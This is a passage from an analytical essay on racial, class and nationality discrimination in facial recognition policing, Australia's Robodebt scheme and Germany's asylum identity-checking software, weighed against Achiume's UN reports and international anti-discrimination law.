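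No single number shows how far the gap has closed. Grother and colleagues refuse to average across algorithms because a customer typically uses only one. The 2025 table also records birthplace instead of race, so it does not show results for Black Americans separately. The evidence suggests that developers can make the gap very small, but whether they have done so has to be checked for each product.

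A system that does well in NIST's tests may do less well in police work. NIST does not test finished commercial products, and the photographs it used in 2019 included none from video surveillance. Poor lighting and awkward angles lead to more missed matches, and cameras that under-expose dark skin can themselves create a racial gap in accuracy. Grother and colleagues therefore advise owners to test their systems on their own images.

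Police also use thresholds differently from airlines. An airline that boards passengers by face needs a high threshold, because false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in. For an investigation after a crime, NIST describes searches with a threshold of zero. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review, even if the culprit is not in the database. The false positive rate for such searches is 100% for every group, so the system would pass a test for equal false positive rates, but the result would be worthless. The outcome depends on how well the reviewer rejects wrong candidates, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often do this poorly and that their performance varies with the race and sex of the faces.

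### Two kinds of intersectional analysis

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, distinguish between a narrow and a broad use of intersectionality. The narrow use measures errors for subgroups such as Black women, while the broad use examines how racism, sexism and other systems of power shape people's lives and aims to change those systems. Achiume defines intersectionality in the broad sense.

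Measuring subgroups is still worthwhile because totals by race and by gender can hide a gap, especially one affecting a small subgroup, as the earlier example of a selection tool showed. In this invented test, every search uses a photograph of someone who is not in the database, so any match is false.

| | Searches | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| White women | 900 | 9 | 1% |
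| Black men | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| **All white people** | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| **All Black people** | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| **All men** | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| **All women** | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |

Black women's error rate is ten times everyone else's, but a comparison by race alone or by gender alone shows less than a twofold difference. The test includes so few Black women that other people's results outweigh theirs in the averages for Black people and for women.

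An American court made a similar mistake in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a case recounted in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025). Five Black women said that the company had hired no Black women before 1964. It had employed white women and Black men, and the court refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case when she coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989.

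The best-known subgroup study in computing is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They found that commercial software made the most errors on women with darker skin. But the software guessed whether a face was male or female and did not identify anyone. Grother and colleagues complain that people often cite studies of this kind as evidence about facial recognition, which works differently.

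Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that testing more subgroups is better than testing race or gender alone but still falls short. On this reading, Crenshaw was describing how institutions produce a hierarchy. In her example, courts used categories that left Black women without protection. Testing more subgroups does not explain how that happens. Hoffmann also objects that fairness researchers look almost entirely at disadvantage and seldom ask who benefits. With police cameras, for instance, they could ask which neighbourhoods have none.

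Subgroups can also become too small to measure. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 possible subgroups, and many would contain almost nobody. In the invented test above, dividing the 100 Black women by disability and immigration status might leave two or three in a subgroup. Mirsch and colleagues point out that researchers who keep only the groups large enough to measure may drop the people who face the worst treatment. They also cite a comparison of eleven repair methods in which improving fairness for one subgroup could reduce it for others that the engineers had not considered.

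Equal error rates also do not give people an equal ability to contest errors. Hoffmann makes this argument about false results in general, and Vethman and colleagues apply it to policing. They ask whether a Black woman whom police have racially profiled would care about more equal error rates if she had little chance to contest the errors. She might well care, since fewer false matches would mean fewer wrongful stops, but she would also have good reason to want a way to challenge a match.

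### Can anyone check the broader analysis?

The practical objection to broad intersectional analysis is that it is hard to specify and even more difficult to verify. Laboratories that test the same software on the same photographs should get the same error rates. But researchers may disagree about where to begin when they study how racism and sexism combine in a city's policing, and a police chief cannot easily tell when the force has complied.

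Even sympathetic practitioners find this difficult. Vethman and colleagues drew 206 recommendations from 63 papers and discussed them with 27 people at a Dutch research institute. Some participants were afraid of doing the analysis badly and wanted a checklist. One asked how anybody could check so many intersections. The participants were volunteers who already cared about the subject, so a typical engineering team would probably find the analysis harder. Mirsch and colleagues offer ten principles instead of a fixed procedure, and concede that applying them is often complex and costly.

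The objection is serious, but narrow testing has a similar gap. Grother and colleagues note that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference is tolerable in any biometric system.

Parts of the broader analysis can also be put into numbers. One example is the make-up of a police database. If a search simply compares a face with each photograph in turn, the chance of at least one false match is

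1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the false match rate for one comparison and n is the number of comparisons that could plausibly go wrong. These are mostly comparisons with people of the same race, sex and age. In a US government study that Grother and colleagues cite, false matches were about 100 times more common among such pairs than among random ones.

Suppose f is 1 in 100,000 and the database holds 20,000 people who resemble the suspect in these ways. The chance of a false match is then 18%. If police have arrested that group more heavily and the database holds 40,000 of them, the chance rises to 33% with the same software. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently and need separate tests. For those that work this way, past policing affects who gets falsely matched, and an auditor who examines only the algorithm will miss this effect.

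An assessment could therefore include the database's composition by race and sex, the locations of cameras, and the time it takes a wrongly matched person to clear her name. Achiume similarly says that states must collect data on people who face several forms of discrimination at once. Such data would not capture everything Hoffmann means by intersectionality, but other researchers could check them.

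### When accuracy helps and when it harms

Suppose a detective searches a mugshot database with a picture of a thief from a shop's camera. The thief has never been arrested, so she is not in the database. The software returns 50 candidates anyway, a reviewer picks the most similar, and police arrest a woman who was at work across town during the theft.

If the thief is not in the database, better software could help her only if the police let it return no candidates. With a threshold, an accurate algorithm would probably reject all 50. Without one, it would still produce a list, and she would depend on the reviewer and on whether the detective checked her alibi. If the thief is in the database, accuracy would help more directly by ranking the thief first. In either case, both she and the police want the system to stop confusing her with someone else.

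In China, the state uses facial recognition cameras to pick out Uighurs by appearance, and Achiume cites reports that it also records their comings and goings. A missed match may let a Uighur visit a friend unrecorded, so every improvement in the software's ability to find Uighurs removes some of that freedom. Fewer false matches would mainly spare people the state was not looking for.

Under the Convention this is direct discrimination, and reducing the error rate is no defence. Using subgroup tests to make the cameras identify Uighur men and women equally well would be perverse, because it would only spread the harm more evenly between them.

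ITIF notes that most algorithms in the 2019 American test missed Black men less often than white men, and offers this as evidence against bias. But whether a lower miss rate benefits Black men depends on how the system is used. It helps a traveller at a passport gate. For a man in a police database, it means that a search is more likely to find him, which is proper if he committed the crime but oppressive if police are tracking him for attending a protest.

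### Bans and regulated police use

Achiume says that preventing discrimination may sometimes require outright bans on public authorities using technologies "until the risk of their harm is sufficiently mitigated". Her example is San Francisco, which had banned local government use of facial recognition software. Her position is more conditional than a call for abolition, and it follows from her view that states must prevent discrimination as well as compensate for it. A ban, like the assessments she wants before adoption, puts the burden on the police to show that a system is safe.

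Achiume does not say what would count as sufficient mitigation. Mirsch and colleagues suggest that an institution should consider not deploying a system when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from entrenched social conditions that the system cannot repair. Read broadly, this test could rule out almost any police tool in an unequal society, including fingerprint databases, so it works better as a reason to look closely at a particular use than as a rule.

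There is a reasonable case for letting police use facial recognition under strict rules. A search may provide the only lead in a murder or abduction, and a ban would give up that lead. Without the software, police often rely on witnesses, who also misidentify strangers. A law could limit searches to serious crimes, require police to test the software on their own images, and forbid arrests without independent evidence. It could also require police to tell the defence that they used a match. The woman in the example would have been safer under those rules, even with mediocre software.

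This argument is strongest for searches after a crime, where police begin with an offence and the suspect can later challenge the evidence in court. In those cases, a temporary ban makes sense if a force cannot yet meet the conditions, and should end when it can. The argument is much weaker for cameras that track everyone through a city. Their main danger is what a government can do with a system that works, and no accuracy test can show that this danger has passed. Achiume's "until" is too permissive for tracking people by ethnicity, and a permanent prohibition fits the Convention better.

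## Benefit and border checks: class and nationality

Achiume argues that systems that sort people by income or passport can also discriminate by race, because poverty and nationality are unevenly distributed across racial groups. Banning cameras that detect ethnicity would not affect these systems. Two of her examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the software that Germany's asylum office uses to check applicants' identities.

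### What Robodebt did

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly and reduces them when the recipient earns money. To find overpayments, the benefits agency, Centrelink, compared the earnings recipients had reported with their annual incomes on file at the tax office. It automated this work in 2016. That November, the responsible minister announced 20,000 "compliance interventions" a week, up from 20,000 a year, according to *The Robodebt Scandal* (Colquhoun, 2023).

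Achiume describes about 20,000 debt letters a week over six months, of which an investigation estimated that 20 to 40% were false positives. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. She also wrongly says that the system used machine learning. Colquhoun quotes the findings of a royal commission that investigated the scheme three years after Achiume wrote. Officials had hoped to use AI, but government data scientists warned that the data might not be good enough. The department settled for fixed rules, in a system the commission called "extremely rigid". In *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023), an AI researcher says the commission's report clearly states that the scheme involved no AI.

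The main rule was income averaging, which divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a café worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Her average is $1,000 a fortnight. If the full benefit is $600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight. She is therefore billed for an overpayment of $500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

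Averaging is accurate for people who earn a steady wage all year but not for those with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, so the error affected people by class more directly than by race. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, writes that the government already held data showing that recipients' incomes were not stable. Carney counts 794,000 false and legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Repayments, write-offs and a later settlement, which a court approved in June 2026, bring the cost to about $2.4 billion.

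Achiume's range of 20 to 40% understates the problem. From July 2017, 764,000 people received notices, and 348,000 of them (46%) never had a debt raised, according to a minister's answer in the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*. The other 416,000 received unlawful debts.

Achiume's mistake about machine learning does little damage to her main argument, since simple division was enough to cause the harm. The mistake matters more for the remedy. She often blames "black box" systems that even programmers cannot explain, but anyone could have understood this one if the government had not kept its method secret. A law limited to AI would not have covered it. Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* reports that Centrelink has since tested machine learning to detect fraud and rank possible debts for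 staff to review.

### Equal error rates, unequal exposure

Achiume says that Robodebt's flaws harm Indigenous Australians the most. She infers this from the fact that they receive benefits at a higher rate, and adds that they face the most barriers to challenging a debt. The following example uses invented numbers to show the first step of the inference.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
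| Checked | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Checked, and owe nothing | 2,400 | 800 |
| Wrongly asked for money | 600 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong demands per 1,000 people | 60 | 20 |

An auditor who examines only the people checked will find equal error rates. But group A is three times as likely to face a check, so it suffers three times the errors per head. In general,

wrong demands per head = share checked × share of those checked who owe nothing × false positive rate.

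Unequal access to redress widens the gap. Suppose three quarters of the wrongly charged people in group B get the demand withdrawn, but only half of those in group A do. That leaves 50 people in group B paying money they do not owe, and 300 in group A, six times as many.

It is less clear that Robodebt followed this pattern. The system checked for mismatches in earnings, so receiving benefits did not by itself expose someone to averaging. A person with no job all year had no earnings to average. If Indigenous recipients were less likely to have had paid work, their exposure would have been lower than their rate of receiving benefits suggests.

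The scheme also left out people in remote areas at first. Leaked cabinet papers discussed adding 40,000 of them, half Indigenous, according to SBS's *Robodebt could target Indigenous welfare recipients in remote areas*. Osborne and Torre (2023) report in *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* that Centrelink started writing to a small number of remote or "vulnerable" recipients only in July 2018, after the six months Achiume describes. Her point about redress looks stronger. Osborne and Torre quote Jon Altman, a professor of Indigenous affairs, who warned that people in dire circumstances would struggle to meet the paperwork demands.

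To settle the matter, the government would have to publish separate figures for Indigenous and non-Indigenous people on how many received benefits, how many got a letter, how many of those owed nothing, how many faced a demand anyway, and how many had it withdrawn. Comparing people with similarly irregular earnings would help separate the effects of race from those of class. Breaking the figures down by gender and remoteness would make the analysis intersectional in the narrow, statistical sense.

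Breaking down the people affected by robodebt by group is clearly possible, at least in part. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt* records a minister's statement that at least 226,780 women received unlawful debt notices and that women were the majority of victims. But when journalists asked how many people in the 2018 trial were Indigenous, the department responsible declined to say, according to SBS's *Concerns as 'vulnerable' welfare recipients targeted by Centrelink robodebt*.

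If the figures did show a heavier burden on Indigenous people, that burden would be hard to defend even if class explained most of it, because a state has no legitimate interest in collecting money it is not owed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing the rules of automated systems for experts to examine, consulting advocacy groups, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. None of the recommendations mentions race or Indigenous people, so a government could carry out all of them without learning whether Achiume was right about racial discrimination.

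### The German asylum office's software

In *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies*, Achiume (2021) describes three tools at Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. Her figures come from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties group that has also supported a lawsuit against the office.

One program that converts Arabic names into Latin letters succeeds for 85 to 90% of Iraqi and Syrian names but only 35% of names from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. French spelling is a likely reason, since a standard conversion may produce "Shukri" for a Tunisian whose passport says "Chokri". A misspelled name can slow down a claim or lead officials to accuse the applicant of giving false information. But an ordinary comparison of error rates would find the fault, and better handling of Maghreb spellings might fix much of it.

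A second program analyses applicants' speech to judge whether they come from where they say. Achiume reports that it relies on Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Syria and its neighbours, and that no specialist has checked how often it is wrong. She fears that officials will disbelieve speakers of other dialects. The fear is reasonable, but she gives no figures for how many claims have failed for this reason. Adding dialects would help, but even software that identified every dialect perfectly would sometimes be wrong about nationality, because a refugee who grew up in a neighbouring country may speak its dialect.

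The third tool reads data from asylum seekers' phones and other devices. Applicants without a valid passport or equivalent must hand over their devices, including laptops and fitness wristbands, along with their login details. They sign a consent form, but many fear that refusing will harm their claim. The practice affected more than half of first-time applicants over two years. About a quarter of attempts failed for technical reasons. In 2018 and 2019 the office successfully read 21,505 phones, of which about 118, or 0.55%, gave cause for concern.

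That percentage means the office searched about 182 phones for each concern it raised, which is a lot of private messages and photographs to copy for so little. It is not an error rate, because some of the other phones may have confirmed an honest applicant's story, although GFF says that most of the reports were unusable. It also doesn't measure how many of the 118 people had lied.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled for an Afghan woman whose phone the office had read. The court held that the office could not routinely read phones without first considering a person's documents and other less intrusive ways of checking identity. The woman won because the search was unnecessary, and she did not have to prove racial discrimination. Parliament revised the power in 2024, and the law now treats copying the data and analysing them as separate steps.

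### Nationality as a proxy for race

In "Digital Racial Borders", Achiume writes that restrictions based on nationality or national origin "can and do operate as proxies for race". She traces passport controls to European empires' efforts to govern the movement of non-white people, and points out that visa rules now mostly restrict citizens of poorer countries. "Asylum seeker" is not a racial category in law, but most asylum seekers in Europe are not white, so a power to search their phones in practice mostly affects non-white people.

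The German rule shows how this can happen without anyone mentioning nationality. It applies to people without passports, so nationals of states that issue few passports or have collapsed face the search more often. The arithmetic is the same as in the benefits example.

Nationality is a rough proxy for race, however. Achiume criticises the automatic gates at Dublin airport, which she says favour nationals of "predominantly white, affluent countries". But a Black French citizen can use them, while a white South African has to queue for an officer. European free-movement law offers a non-racial explanation and may justify the gates, but phone searches that seldom yield anything are much harder to justify.

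Achiume also argues that non-citizens face more experimentation because they have fewer legal protections. Border agencies have wide discretion and courts seldom review what they do, so they can try unproven tools with little legal risk. Her examples include iBorderCtrl, an EU project that scanned travellers' faces for signs of lying and reportedly failed a test at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. She also describes how, in January 2020, the United States began taking DNA from everyone in immigration custody and adding it to a criminal database, though most immigration detainees are held over civil infractions.

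The DNA programme is good evidence because people's legal status exposes them to it. Achiume does not make the comparison needed to support her wider claim that experiments at borders are "uniquely" dangerous. Robodebt was also an untested system, and Australia used it on hundreds of thousands of people. It lasted more than three years even though most of them could vote and sue.

### Citizens, non-citizens and the Convention

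The hardest legal objection to Achiume's border argument is that, under Article 1(2), the Convention does not apply to distinctions a state makes between citizens and non-citizens. Every state reserves some rights, such as unconditional entry, for its citizens.

In February 2021 the International Court of Justice read the Convention narrowly in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*. The Emirates had expelled Qataris and barred them from entering during a diplomatic dispute. Qatar argued that this was discrimination based on "national origin", one of the grounds in the Convention's definition. The court held, by eleven votes to six, that the term does not cover current nationality. It reasoned that origin is fixed at birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that can change. It added that "collateral or secondary effects" on people of Qatari origin did not make the measures racial discrimination.

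States also have an interest in knowing who is applying for asylum. A Moroccan who poses as a Syrian may get protection meant for people fleeing a war. When applicants have no documents, officials need some other evidence of nationality, and an interpreter's guess about an accent can be wrong too.

Achiume answers that the violations she describes happen because of national origin, race, ethnicity and religion, and "cannot be dismissed as permissible distinctions between citizens and non-citizens". The committee that monitors the Convention largely agrees with her. In 2004 it said that treating people differently by citizenship is discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The court considered this view in the Qatar case but declined to follow it. Achiume's report, dated ten months after the judgment, does not mention the case. On identity checks, she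 replies that evidence from phones is too unreliable to serve the state's purpose, and that judges cannot assess it because the algorithms are secret.

How well these replies work depends on the tool. Phone searches separate asylum seekers from citizens, and then separate applicants by whether they have papers. After the Qatar ruling, a claim that this breaches the Convention looks weak, and the Afghan woman's arguments from necessity and privacy are more promising. The name and dialect programs, by contrast, treat some non-citizens worse than others, so Article 1(2) doesn't obviously cover them. Their errors also depend on a person's name or speech. A Tunisian who became a Syrian citizen would keep the same name and the same risk of error, so the basis for the unequal treatment is much closer to ethnic or national origin than to current nationality.

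A later judgment, *Ukraine v. Russian Federation* (2024), supports her argument. The court accepted that a neutral measure can be racial discrimination if it harms a protected group more than others and the difference cannot be explained on other grounds. Germany could answer that the gap in the name program is a technical accident, but that answer would become less convincing the longer the office knew about the gap without fixing it.

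### Mitigation rather than abolition

Achiume writes in "Digital Racial Borders" that human rights law on its own can be no more than "a project of mitigation rather than abolition of unjust structures". Undoing racial borders would require remaking the international law that underpins borders. She still thinks mitigation is worthwhile, because tighter limits on governments and companies would save lives.

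Achiume is more pessimistic in one passage of her 2021 report, where she says that without a fundamental shift away from racist and anti-migrant politics "there can be no redress" for the discriminatory effects of digital borders. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the Afghan woman obtained redress from a German court while European migration politics stayed much as they were. The essay's claim is easier to defend. It says that such a remedy helps the person who sues and others in her position, but does not change visa rules or reduce border deaths.

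Her practical demands are mitigation in this sense. She calls for mandatory equality assessments at borders, which would give refugees and migrants a part in designing the systems. She also asks for an immediate moratorium on buying, selling, transferring and using surveillance technology until safeguards exist. The assessments suit the name and dialect programs, because testing would reveal their faults. The moratorium suits the phone searches better, but as worded it would also ground a drone that finds a sinking boat, whether the operator then calls a rescue ship or, as Achiume describes in the Mediterranean, alerts the Libyan coastguard to take the passengers back.

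An assessment that compared a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips would have exposed Robodebt's error and might have stopped the scheme. But officials ignored internal warnings about its legality, and they could have ignored an assessment too. Carney notes that ministers and public servants have a vested interest in keeping the savings that such schemes promise. Australia has now carried out most of the accountability reforms the royal commission recommended, yet he finds that a future scheme could still keep its workings secret. Courts stopped Robodebt because it was illegal, and he doubts that the old safeguards would have stopped an equally harmful but lawful scheme without a change of government. An assessment would therefore need to be public, and someone outside the department would need the power to act on it.

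The European Union has enacted part of what Achiume asks for. Its AI Act classes many systems that assess asylum claims or eligibility for benefits as high-risk, and public bodies must assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights before first using them. The Act does not require public bodies to design the systems together with the people affected. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties for asylum and benefit systems to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a European version of Robodebt, which divided annual incomes by 26, would probably need no assessment under the Act.
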